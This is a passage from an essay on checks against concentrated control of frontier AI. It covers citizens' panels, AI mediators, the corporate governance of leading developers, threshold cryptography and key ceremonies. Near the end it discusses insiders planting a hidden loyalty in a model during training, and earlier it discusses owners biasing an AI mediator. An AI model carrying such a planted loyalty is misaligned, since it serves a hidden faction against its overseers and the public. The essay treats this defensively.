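Organisers outside the companies have held panels closer to the Belgian kind. In November 2025 the AI Center at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, and the University of Geneva convened 40 citizens of French-speaking Switzerland. The citizens produced 20 proposals, and the organisers also surveyed 734 residents, according to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). In spring 2026 a one-day event in Edinburgh brought together 99 people, though they attended as representatives of interested groups. The event's report called for a full citizens' assembly on AI, according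 to the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*.

### When AI writes the common statement

A discussion among 40 people takes days and several facilitators, so researchers have tried to use AI to include more people. The best-known experiment is Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described in *Science* in 2024. British participants in small groups each wrote down an opinion on a political question. A language model drafted many group statements, and a second model predicted how each participant would rank them. The system returned the statement predicted to win the most support. Participants then criticised it, and the system wrote a revised version.

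The 5,734 people in the experiments preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their views on the question often moved closer together afterwards. The revised statements also gave weight to the minority's criticisms. The researchers got similar results in an online assembly that reflected the British population. This is good evidence that AI can draft a compromise that people accept, but weaker evidence about decisions with winners and losers, because the statements were not binding.

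A mediator that writes the proposals has some of the same power as a chair who sets a council's agenda. If a group would accept any of several statements, the mediator's owner could train it to favour the one that suits the owner. Participants can object to the statement they receive, but they don't see the drafts the mediator discarded. The owner has a clear conflict of interest if it is also the company the panel is supposed to restrain.

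The bias need not be deliberate. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist*, which found that the outputs of 25 leading models often reflected more extreme values than those of the average person in the 88 countries of the World Values Survey. Some models' outputs were more secular or more individualist than the views of any society in the survey. Using several models from different companies would record where their outputs differ, but a few companies would still control them all. A safer arrangement would let the panel choose the mediator, inspect the rejected drafts and compare the result with a human facilitator's version.

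AI could also take the participants' place. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a public platform on which AI agents, each set up with one person's views, deliberate on that person's behalf. Such a system could include people who have no time to attend, but its owner would influence both the mediator and the participants.

### Landemore's case and Lafont's objection

Landemore argues for citizens' panels because a few companies and governments are making decisions about AI for everyone else. She wants more people to have a say before consequential decisions are made. In earlier work on democracy, she argued that a randomly chosen group brings more varied experience to a problem than a group of similar experts. She has also proposed giving such groups legislative power.

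Landemore proposes that AI companies use their chatbots to consult hundreds of millions of people within months and draft a basic statement of what AI should and should never do. Correcting the draft would take longer. People would first debate it with one another online, helped by AI facilitators. National citizens' assemblies would follow, with referendums where possible, and a global assembly could approve, amend or replace the text. Landemore compares its force to that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce, though governments that flout it damage their reputations.

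The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that panels should not have the power to decide, because everyone else would have to defer to them blindly. Panel members resemble the public when they arrive, but they then spend days with experts and change their minds, as deliberation is meant to make people do. The more their views change, the less their conclusions match those of people who did not take part. Citizens outside the panel must then obey a decision made by strangers who have not persuaded them and whom they cannot vote out.

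Defenders of panels can reply that people already defer to judges, regulators and legislators, often without knowing the reasons for their decisions. But voters can remove legislators and choose a party whose general outlook they share. Defenders can also reply that everyone has an equal chance of serving, but that chance is small even in German-speaking Belgium, where a panel of 50 every year for sixty years would seat 3,000 people, about 4% of the present population.

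Referendums are a better answer because they let a panel propose and the public decide. Ireland has tried this several times. In 2018 about 66% of voters agreed to remove a constitutional ban on abortion, after a citizens' assembly had recommended change. In 2024, however, voters rejected two amendments on family and care, based on another assembly's work, by roughly two to one and three to one. The government had changed the wording, so the defeats don't cleanly show how far the public disagreed with the assembly, but they do show why one cannot assume that the two agree.

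Lafont's objection is especially serious for AI if the panel sees secret evidence, such as how a model could help someone build a weapon, because other citizens could not then check the panel's reasons. The objection is much weaker against a panel that can demand a public answer or make parliament vote on a matter it would rather avoid. Lafont accepts panels that help the public challenge officials. A panel that could send a disputed model release to parliament would give citizens real influence without requiring everyone else to obey the panel's decisions.

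Once experts have explained the consequences, members of a citizens' panel can judge how much risk the public should bear for cheaper medicine, or whose orders a military system should refuse. But they can't monitor a company's servers or respond to an attack overnight. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* suggests that a panel could limit in advance what officials may do in an emergency, and review afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately.

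### Has a panel bound an AI company?

No citizens' panel has yet been able to bind a frontier developer. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta decided what to do with the views they collected, and could legally have ignored them all. The 40 citizens in Switzerland had even less influence over a developer, because a university convened them. The clearest effects so far are a principle in one company's constitution and some revised passages in another's rules of behaviour. These changes affect one control point, but no panel has decided who holds a company's model weights, how much computing power it may use or whether it may release a model.

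A legislature could change this by giving a panel a legal role. A modest first step would be to adopt the Belgian procedure, under which a developer would have to answer each recommendation in public, justify refusals and return a year later. A stronger law could suspend a release until parliament had considered the panel's objection.

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) would give citizens a more ambitious task, deciding how fast frontier AI should advance. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for slower progress at the frontier and promised independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Landemore and Tang argue that companies and governments might all prefer a shared slowdown, but each will slow down only if it can see the others doing the same. Evaluators whom the companies engage, and who apply the companies'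 own risk thresholds, cannot give a rival government that assurance. Landemore and Tang therefore propose a global citizens' assembly, independent of both companies and governments. The assembly would still need evaluators to tell it what the companies were doing, and someone with the power to make the companies follow a decision to slow down.

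## Who can overrule the leaders of AI companies

No citizens' panel can yet force an AI company to change a decision, so directors, shareholders and staff have the best chance of stopping its chief executive. In an ordinary company, shareholders elect a board of directors, which appoints and can dismiss the chief executive. Managers decide which products to release, but the board can block a release. The leading AI companies have changed this structure, mostly with two legal devices.

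Supervoting shares carry more votes than ordinary ones. Suppose a founder owns 10 of a company's 100 shares, and each of those 10 has ten votes while the rest have one. The founder casts 100 votes and everyone else casts 90, so the founder can choose the whole board while owning a tenth of the company. The board has the legal power to dismiss the founder, but the founder can replace the directors before they use it.

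A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance returns to shareholders against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. In Delaware, where both Anthropic and OpenAI are incorporated, only shareholders can sue over how the directors strike that balance. The status therefore allows directors to put safety ahead of profit but does little to make them do so.

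### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Two bodies share control of the company, according to the prospectus it filed that October, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects and can remove a majority of the directors. The Founder LLC, which belongs to the seven co-founders, casts 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors. The trust fills four of the seven board seats and the founders control the other three, according to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026).

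Each body gets its power from a single share that pays nothing. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each co-founder has about 240 million ordinary shares and that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, so the seven together own roughly a tenth. They have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, which would leave them with about 2% of the company but still 50.1% of the vote. Public investors split the remaining 49.9%, and Amazon and Google hold mainly shares without votes.

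The founders can use this power only if most of them agree on how to vote their special share. Otherwise, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of the public shareholders, who in effect decide the matter. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, therefore needs the support of other founders, although one of the seven is his sister Daniela, the president. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found two irrevocable agreements that also let him vote the shares of two charities.

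If Anthropic's trustees think a new model is too dangerous to release, they can't order the company to hold it back, because they have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They can advise the executives and, if that fails, ask the four directors they elected to intervene, replacing any who refuse. Those four could then outvote the other three directors and tell management to stop the release, or dismiss the chief executive.

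This takes time and requires four directors. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the trust had only three in office on 7 October 2026 because one seat had been empty since a resignation in May. That left three trust-appointed directors and three others, and the company's charter at the time let the chief executive, whom the trust might want to overrule, break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

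The trustees also have to find out about a problem before it is too late to act. The pre-listing charter required Anthropic to warn the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. That requirement covers the model weights, one of the most important control points. It is less clear who makes the final decision on an ordinary release. The law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement to defer to the board. Under the 2024 version of Anthropic's safety policy, the chief executive and a designated safety officer made the final judgment and had to share it with the board and the trust before going ahead.

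### Who picks the trustees

Anthropic says the existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic". Trustees serve one-year terms, so each regularly needs the others' support to stay. The founders helped select the first trustees. A group that picks its own successors can preserve its independence, or its lack of independence, for a long time. Frazier called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

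*Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists four trustees in October 2026: Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity and chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Stubbs. The fifth seat was empty because the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had left in August to become an Anthropic executive. Nothing suggests that Cuéllar favoured the company while he was a trustee. But the other trustees now know that a senior job there is possible, and the hope of a future job is a common reason overseers come to favour the companies they oversee. A rule requiring former trustees to wait several years before working for Anthropic would remove this incentive.

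In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. Its members have plenty of experience running institutions, but they would probably have to rely on specialists to judge a disputed safety test, and many of those specialists work for the company.

### How the trust can be changed

Until late October 2026, outsiders could not read the rules that govern the trust. Its drafters had outlined them in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. Most changes needed the trustees' consent, but a large enough majority of stockholders could amend the arrangement without it. The required majority would grow as the technology became more powerful. The drafters called this power a failsafe that protected stockholders against the trustees.

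*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 forum post, pointed out that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything the company's stockholders disliked. On 22 October 2026, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt*, a German translation of a Wall Street Journal article, still described the trust as opaque and its terms as undisclosed. Four days later, Anthropic filed the trust agreement and the founders' agreement with its prospectus, so anyone can now read both.

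The critics are partly right. Changing the structure takes the agreement of several groups, which makes it hard for outside investors to get rid of the trust. The founders cast 50.1% of general votes, so no large majority of those votes is possible without them. But Mowshowitz concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. The employees vote through Class E stock, which gives them votes on a few protected matters but no money. The trust is therefore a real check on a chief executive who has lost the support of the other founders or the staff, but a much weaker one if the chief executive has the support of both.

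The founders' special share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in their joint company for 90 days. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic will then have a staggered board, with directors in three groups that serve overlapping three-year terms. On a board of seven, an investor who won every contested seat would still need two annual elections to gain a majority. The trust would still elect most of the directors, so the staggered terms would matter most if it lost that right.

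Because the trust controls most of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and does not need an independent committee to nominate directors. It has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee. In October 2026, both members of the board's safety and risk committee were directors from outside the company's management.

### The week OpenAI's board lost

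Anthropic's trust has not been publicly tested, but OpenAI's board has. In November 2023 OpenAI's business was controlled by a non-profit, whose directors had the legal right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. They did so on 17 November, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Investors had no vote, and Altman owned no shares he could use to resist.

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, supplied its computing power and offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. The directors could appoint a new chief executive, but they could not make the staff work for one, and the company would have been worth very little without its researchers. Altman returned after four days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats.

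The board had formal authority over Altman throughout, but it lost actual authority within a weekend because it depended on the cooperation of people who preferred him. The directors made this worse by telling staff very little about their reasons, so employees had to choose between a leader they knew and an accusation they could not judge. Many also stood to lose money if a planned sale of employee shares fell through.

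An independent review by the law firm WilmerHale later attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than to concerns about AI safety, as Stokel-Walker reports, although people often describe the episode as a safety board losing to commercial interests. The review also found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require them to remove him. The case is therefore poor evidence about what happens when a board tries to block a dangerous model, but much better evidence that a right to dismiss someone can be almost useless when staff and suppliers oppose the dismissal. The board would have had that weakness whatever the directors' motives.

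### What OpenAI changed in 2025

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its business became a public benefit corporation controlled by the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation owns 26% of the business, but its control comes from a separate right to appoint and remove every director. OpenAI confirmed this right in a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general.

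The memorandum also strengthened the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can demand changes to safety procedures and halt the release of a model even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. On paper, the committee has more power than Anthropic's trustees, because they have to act through the board.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, an internal group of staff assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. Altman or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The committee can halt a release, but OpenAI does not need its approval to go ahead, so the model comes out if the committee does nothing. The committee therefore needs to see the test results early and needs people who can tell when something is missing from them.

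Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business they supervise, so dismissing the business's directors for taking too many risks might mean dismissing themselves. Ellen Aprill, a professor of tax law, thinks the settlement protects the public better than OpenAI's earlier proposals did, but she told Stokel-Walker that for directors with both roles "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has made some exceptions. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends meetings of the commercial board without a vote.

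Two independent members can raise an alarm but cannot outvote the rest. The overlap has a practical benefit, because directors who sit on both boards know much more about the business than a separate group would. A sensible compromise would be to let some directors sit on both boards, but require that a majority of the foundation's directors, and everyone on the safety committee, have no seat on the business's board and receive no pay from the business.

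The attorney general's involvement makes these commitments harder to drop than an internal policy, which OpenAI could rewrite by itself, but they are still open to negotiation. One person interviewed by Fortune (2026) said it would not be surprising if OpenAI asked for changes if the structure made it harder to sell shares to the public. Nobody has tried the new powers in a crisis. If the foundation dismissed Altman, it would have a clearer legal position than the board had in 2023 but face the same problem with staff and suppliers.

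### Founders and parent companies elsewhere

Other leading developers have fewer internal checks. Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes at Meta, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*. Meta's directors can formally dismiss him, but he can replace them at the next board election.

Elon Musk is even harder to remove at SpaceX, which has owned the AI developer xAI since February 2026. Only holders of the company's Class B shares can remove him from the board or his executive posts, and he owns about 91.6% of those shares. Whitehead and Nash (2026) observe in *The resignation of Jensen Huang marks the end of an era* that he could lose his job only by voting for his own removal. They add that SpaceX has moved its legal home to Texas, where shareholders need a 3% stake to challenge the board in court. At SpaceX's valuation, that stake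 is worth more than $50 billion.

Google DeepMind is a unit of Google, whose parent company, Alphabet, is a traditional profit-making corporation. DeepMind's leaders answer to Google's management, which can overrule them on a release or replace them. DeepMind negotiated for years for more legal independence from Google, but the talks ended in 2021 without success. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held about half of its votes through supervoting shares.

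| Company | Who chooses the directors | Who can remove the leader | Who decides on a release | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The trust chooses four, the founders three | The board | Executives, with no clear duty to ask the board | The board, whose majority the trust can replace |
| OpenAI | The foundation | The board, which the foundation can replace | The chief executive or a delegate | The foundation's safety committee |
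| Meta | Shareholders, with about 60% of votes held by Zuckerberg | The board, which Zuckerberg can replace | Zuckerberg's management | Zuckerberg |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Shareholders, with a majority of votes held by Musk | Class B shareholders, which in practice means Musk | Musk's management | Musk |
| Google DeepMind | No separate control, since Google owns it | Google's management | Google's management | Google's management and Alphabet's board |

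A parent company can restrain the head of its AI unit, so DeepMind's leader is in a weaker position than Musk. But the parent's executives gain whatever power the unit's leader lacks. The founders' votes at Anthropic are less dangerous than they would be in one person's hands, since seven people have to reach some agreement and a separate body picks most of the board. But the seven are colleagues who started a company together, so an event that swayed one of them, such as an emergency in which rivals seemed about to overtake the company, could well sway most of the others.

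### A founder who did go

On 12 November 2026 Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers depend on, announced that its founder, Jensen Huang, had resigned as president, chief executive and board member. The board had accepted his resignation the day before, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Founder Jensen Huang Resigns as President, CEO and Board Member* (2026). Nvidia gave no reason and put its finance chief, Colette Kress, in charge while it looked for a successor. Whitehead and Nash write that days earlier the directors had opened an investigation focused on an affair between Huang and an alleged Chinese spy. Katsuyama (2026) reports in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns amid affairs scandal and Congressional scrutiny* that Congress was also scrutinising the matter.

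Huang had run Nvidia since 1993 and made it one of the most valuable companies in the world. But he held less than 4% of the votes, because every Nvidia share carries one vote. Whitehead and Nash credit this structure with keeping him accountable to an independent board. They think this kind of accountability is ending, because the AI companies now selling shares have given their founders much stronger protection.

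Votes cannot be the whole explanation. Altman had no votes, yet he returned within four days. He had the support of the staff and the main investor, and his opponents had not explained themselves. Huang's directors were dealing with a possible security problem that Congress was already asking about, and his quick resignation spared them a vote to dismiss him. This doesn't show that the same board would stop a profitable product because it endangered the public. Reports within days of the announcement suggested that Huang hoped to come back.

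### Does any structure hold out against money?

In *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, the law professor Maroussia Lévesque compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Lévesque finds that the three have very different legal forms and make similar promises to benefit humanity, yet all resolve conflicts "in favor of financial interest". Training and running advanced models costs so much that every developer has to keep raising money, regardless of its charter.

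Anthropic defends control by founders and trustees as a way to shield its mission from investors who want faster profits. It told prospective shareholders that the co-founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Public shareholders cannot vote out directors who delay a release, and a hostile buyer cannot take over the company simply by buying shares. Anthropic may need that protection. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) reports that it will probably spend its first years on the market asking investors for patience while it burns through billions of dollars.

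But investors can also apply pressure through contracts, which supervoting shares don't protect against. Rijo reports, from the agreements that Anthropic filed with its prospectus, that Google can tie 30 billion dollars of funding to revenue targets. He also reports that Broadcom has committed to accept up to 42 billion dollars of notes in place of rent for chips, at 9% interest in normal conditions and 13% after certain breaches. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total commitments for computing power at roughly 800 billion dollars. A board that held back a major model for a year would have to explain to lenders and suppliers how the company would meet its obligations, and they could put pressure on the board without having a vote.

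Anthropic has given up some money for its mission by putting about 5% of its shares into a fund for charitable work. Those shares would be worth around $75 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation expected in October. Giving them away counts against the strongest version of Lévesque's finding, but slowing down a product is a harder sacrifice. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic would bring in outside evaluators on its own but would slow its frontier research only if the whole industry slowed down too.

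The three companies in Lévesque's comparison compete with one another, so each may give way to commercial pressure because the other two would overtake it if it didn't. If so, the same structures might work much better under a law that bound all three. The comparison can't show how the companies would have behaved with ordinary boards, because if a trustee quietly talked the executives out of a release, there would be no public trace of it.

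Supporters of founder control sometimes point to investors' returns. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that technology companies with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years on the market, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. These figures may reassure someone buying Anthropic's shares, although founders with unusually promising companies are also the ones who can insist on keeping control, which could explain some of the difference. The figures don't show whether founders will use their control for the public.

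Protecting an AI company from its investors has both benefits and drawbacks for limiting the concentration of power. Shareholders who care only about money are poorly suited to protecting public safety, but they have a strong interest in removing a chief executive who starts using the company's AI for personal political ends. A company that keeps shareholders out therefore needs someone else who can act. Anthropic gives that power to its trust and OpenAI to its foundation, while Meta and SpaceX have given it to nobody else.

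### What leverage do employees keep?

Employees decided the outcome at OpenAI in 2023 because the company could not run without them. But employees with this power won't necessarily oppose the leader. OpenAI's employees saved their leader's job, and Anthropic's could likewise side with the founders against the trust.

Employees' leverage will shrink as AI takes over their work, which has already begun to happen at Anthropic. If AI systems could keep nine-tenths of a company's work going, a walkout like the one threatened against OpenAI's board would reduce output by only a tenth. A smaller workforce is also cheaper to win over. A bonus fund of 500 million dollars would give 5,000 people 100,000 dollars each, but would give 50 people 10 million dollars each.

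The few employees who remained might be very hard to replace. An engineer who controls access to the model weights, or who can read an AI system's records, could stop or expose a scheme that hundreds of ordinary employees would never see. Their power would depend on their jobs, and a chief executive planning such a scheme would have strong reason to give those jobs to loyal people or to AI as well.

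Anthropic's Class E stock suggests a way for employees to keep some influence, since their legal votes would still count even if their work became less valuable. The protection is currently fragile. Rijo reports that employees forfeit the stock if they go to work for a rival, so staff who left for one, as OpenAI's employees threatened to do, would lose their votes. Managers also decide whom to hire and dismiss. If the employee vote keeps its powers while the workforce shrinks, a chief executive could eventually choose most of the voters, much as Stalin appointed the party officials who later chose his colleagues. Letting employees keep their votes for some years after they leave, whatever the reason, would make this harder.

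When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in 2023, some 700 employees chose whom to follow. In a company run mostly by AI, a board could replace the chief executive in an afternoon without winning over the staff, provided the AI systems followed whoever lawfully held the office. Whether they did would depend on instructions that somebody had written long before the dispute.

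## Requiring several people to approve critical actions

Threshold authorisation requires at least k of n designated people, such as three out of five, to approve an action. If the rule exists only on paper, a chief executive can tell an engineer to ignore it. But a company can build the rule into its machines, so that a server copies the model weights only when the command carries digital signatures from three of the five people, each made with that person's own secret key. An engineer then can't carry out an improper order, and the chief executive has to persuade three of the five or find a way around the server.

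Four kinds of action at an AI developer would suit such a rule:

- Copying the weights, because nobody can reliably recall a copy.
- Starting a large training run, which could produce a more capable model that few people know about.
- Changing a model's rules of behaviour, for example by putting an executive's orders above the law.
- Giving someone unrestricted access to a model without guardrails, the training and filters that make it refuse dangerous requests.

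As with a council's votes, stopping something should take fewer approvals than starting it.

### Splitting a secret into shares

The cryptographer Adi Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, started from a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet to open only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. Every group of five must lack the key to at least one lock, and that lock must be different for each group, because any two groups together contain at least six people and must be able to open the cabinet. There are 462 ways to choose five people from eleven, so there must be 462 locks. Each scientist needs a key to the lock for every group of five that excludes them, and there are 252 such groups.

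Shamir replaced the locks with points on a curve. Two points determine a straight line, but infinitely many lines pass through a single point. A small example uses arithmetic modulo 11, which keeps only the remainder after division by 11. Let the secret be 7. The person setting up the scheme picks a slope at random, say 3, which gives the line

f(x) = 7 + 3x

The line's value is 10 at x = 1, 13 at x = 2 and 16 at x = 3. Modulo 11, these become 10, 2 and 5, so the three holders receive the shares (1, 10), (2, 2) and (3, 5). The secret is the line's value at x = 0.

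Any two holders can work back to it:

- Holders 1 and 2 see the value change by 2 − 10 = −8, which is 3 modulo 11. One step back from x = 1 gives 10 − 3 = 7.
- Holders 2 and 3 see a change of 5 − 2 = 3. Two steps back from x = 2 give 2 − 6 = −4, which is 7.
- Holders 1 and 3 see a change of 5 − 10 = −5, or 6 modulo 11, over two steps. That is 3 per step, and 10 − 3 = 7 again.

Without another share, Holder 1 knows only that the line passes through (1, 10). If the secret were 0, the slope would be 10; if it were 1, the slope would be 9, and so on up to a secret of 10 and a slope of 0. Exactly one slope fits each of the eleven possible secrets, and every slope was equally likely, so Holder 1 learns nothing about the secret from the share, even with a more powerful computer or a more capable AI.

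To require three shares rather than two, the scheme uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine. Real systems use a very large prime number instead of 11, so that nobody can guess the secret.

The holders can replace their shares without changing the secret. The line 7 + 5x gives the new shares (1, 1), (2, 6) and (3, 0). A thief who stole holder 1's old share and holder 2's new one would calculate a secret of 3 instead of 7. Replacing shares matters when someone leaves the company, since a former holder may have kept a copy. It protects the secret only if the remaining holders destroy their old shares.

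Shamir also showed how to give senior people more weight. If a company requires three shares to sign a cheque and gives its president three, each vice-president two and every other executive one, the president can sign alone. This may be convenient for cheques, but an AI company with the same arrangement could advertise a three-share rule that does not restrain its leader.

### Signing without rebuilding the key

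In Shamir's cheque example, three executives insert their cards into a machine, which rebuilds the signing key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. Someone who had tampered with the machine could keep the rebuilt key and sign cheques alone from then on.

Joint signing, which cryptographers call a threshold signature, avoids this danger. Each holder uses their share of the key to produce part of a signature, and the parts combine into a complete signature without anyone assembling the whole key.

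Using the same small numbers, suppose that signing a message means multiplying it by the secret, 7. The signature for the message 4 is then 4 × 7 = 28, or 6 modulo 11. Holders 1 and 2 could recover the secret by doubling the first share's value and subtracting the second's. Instead, each multiplies their part of that calculation by the message. Holder 1 sends 2 × 10 × 4 = 80, or 3 modulo 11, and holder 2 sends −2 × 4 = −8, which is also 3 modulo 11. The two parts add up to 6, the correct signature. This toy version is not secure, because anyone can find the secret by dividing the signature by the message. Real schemes replace the multiplication with operations that are impractical to reverse.

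Joint signing works well for commands such as starting a training run. It protects the weights less well, because a computer has to decrypt them to run the model. Engineers who control that computer might copy the weights from its memory without asking any key holder, so changes to its software need joint approval too.

### The cost in availability

Each additional approval required makes theft harder but delay more likely. The table assumes that there are five holders, that each can be reached 90% of the time, that a thief has a 5% chance of stealing any one share, and that all these chances are independent.

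| Approvals needed | Enough holders are reachable | The thief gets enough shares |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99.999% | 22.6% |
| 2 of 5 | 99.95% | 2.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 99.1% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 91.9% | 0.003% |
| 5 of 5 | 59.0% | 0.00003% |

Requiring three of five shares is a good compromise here, because the company can still act after losing two shares and a thief would need at least three. If all five were required, the company would be unable to act about 40% of the time, and any one holder could block it indefinitely. But a war or an epidemic could make several holders unreachable at once, and the table would then greatly understate the risk of the company being unable to act.

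### The two-person rule for nuclear weapons

The US armed forces require at least two people for any authorised access to a nuclear weapon. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* calls this the most important part of procedural security. Each person must understand the task well enough to notice when the other does something wrong.

The US Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) sets rules for the pair. Both must pass a reliability screening, and two people with only interim certification cannot work as a team. A guard at the entrance cannot count as the second person for someone inside. The people who store and count the tamper seals cannot be the ones who install them. A violation occurs if a lone person has the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, even if nothing happens to it.

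At missile silos, the crew must turn two launch keys that are too far apart for one person to reach in time, according to The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*. The crew also needs a launch code from outside, so two officers acting together could not start a war with their keys alone.

People can still get careless about a two-person rule. In 2013 the Air Force punished missile officers in two cases for leaving a blast door open at an underground command post. AFP's *US officers left blast door open at nuclear missile posts* (2013) explains that crews may open the door only when both officers are awake. In the incidents TIME described, one of the two was asleep, and officials said that many similar violations had gone undetected. Other safeguards stood between an intruder and the door, so the lapses did not enable an intruder to launch a missile. But they show that crews can come to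 treat a rule requiring two alert people as if it required only that two people be present.

The rule also doesn't apply to the president. The Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024) explains that the president can order a nuclear strike without the agreement of Congress or any military leader. Officers may question an order's legality, but this is more likely to lead to discussion and changes than to a refusal. The system's designers wanted speed because a president might have less than ten minutes to decide while enemy missiles were on their way. An AI company could copy this arrangement by requiring two engineers to approve every transfer of weights while letting the chief executive order both to approve. That would protect the company from a rogue engineer but leave its leader's power almost unchanged.

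### Who holds the internet's root key

The domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, relies on outsiders to meet an approval threshold. Its operators sign their answers digitally so that computers can detect forgeries, and the chain of signatures leads back to one root key. Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), an affiliate of the non-profit ICANN, manages this key as part of a set of duties called the IANA functions.

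About four times a year, staff and outside volunteers meet in Culpeper, Virginia, or El Segundo, California, for a key ceremony, where they use the root key to sign the working keys for the next three months. The root key stays inside tamper-resistant devices that never connect to a network. APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), by one of the volunteers, says that a device can destroy the key if it detects tampering.

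IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven officers to activate a device. Each site has its own seven officers, who must come from separate organisations with no ties to PTI, ICANN or Verisign, the company that maintains the root of the system. They keep the keys to on-site deposit boxes containing the smart cards that activate the device. Every card has the same published PIN, 11223344, so security depends on keeping the cards under separate control in a guarded room. Another seven volunteers hold shares of a key that unlocks the backups, and five of them must take part in a recovery.

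According to IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives*, the current officers for Virginia come from Australia, Sweden, the Czech Republic, the United States, Zimbabwe, Chile and Sri Lanka. An organisation that wanted to pressure three officers at one site would therefore have to reach people with different employers, mostly in different countries. Vinton Cerf, one of the internet's designers, held a seat from 2010 to 2013, and four of the 21 current holders have served since 2010.

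The system had two serious difficulties in 2020, both in getting access to the key. Kim Davies, PTI's president, recounts in *Managing the Trust Anchor of the DNS against Adversity* that a safe in California would not open in February, and that drilling through the lock took about 20 hours over two days. Then the pandemic stopped international travel. Without a ceremony, signature checks would have begun to fail in July and many websites could have become unreachable. ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020) included a ceremony with only staff in the room, which the designers had provided for as disaster recovery. In April four volunteers handed their credentials to staff members, who acted for them while the volunteers watched remotely. The participants signed nine months of keys at once to avoid another meeting that year.

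Staff had also considered drilling open the volunteers' deposit boxes. On a mailing list, Sergey Myasoedov objected that using the credentials without their holders present would "shatter confidence" in the arrangement. The volunteers have less power to refuse than the three-of-seven rule suggests, because staff in the building could break into the boxes. But it would be hard for staff to do this secretly, because ICANN streams the ceremonies, publishes the recordings and brings in an outside auditor.

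The arrangement still works. On 11 October 2026 the operators replaced the root key as planned, although they received reports that some systems had been affected, according to Japan's domain registry, JPRS (*ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表*, 2026). They had generated the new key in April 2024. An AI developer could use this kind of ceremony for a few major decisions a year, but not for daily research.

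### Safeguards for AI developers

One of several ways Forethought proposes to divide control inside an AI company is separation of duties, in which different teams control different stages of a model's development. The team that selects the training data, for example, would not also run the training and test the result. Someone who wanted to plant a hidden loyalty would then have to get help from several teams or keep them from noticing. Forethought wants human teams to keep these separate roles even after AI can do all the development work.

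Several people would also review every piece of code used to build a model. Immediately after training, the company would take a fingerprint of the weights, a short string of characters calculated from the whole file. Changing a single weight would almost certainly change the fingerprint. If several people keep copies of the fingerprint in different places, each can check later that nobody has altered the model since. This check cannot detect a hidden loyalty that someone planted during training, because the fingerprint would be taken from a model that already had it.

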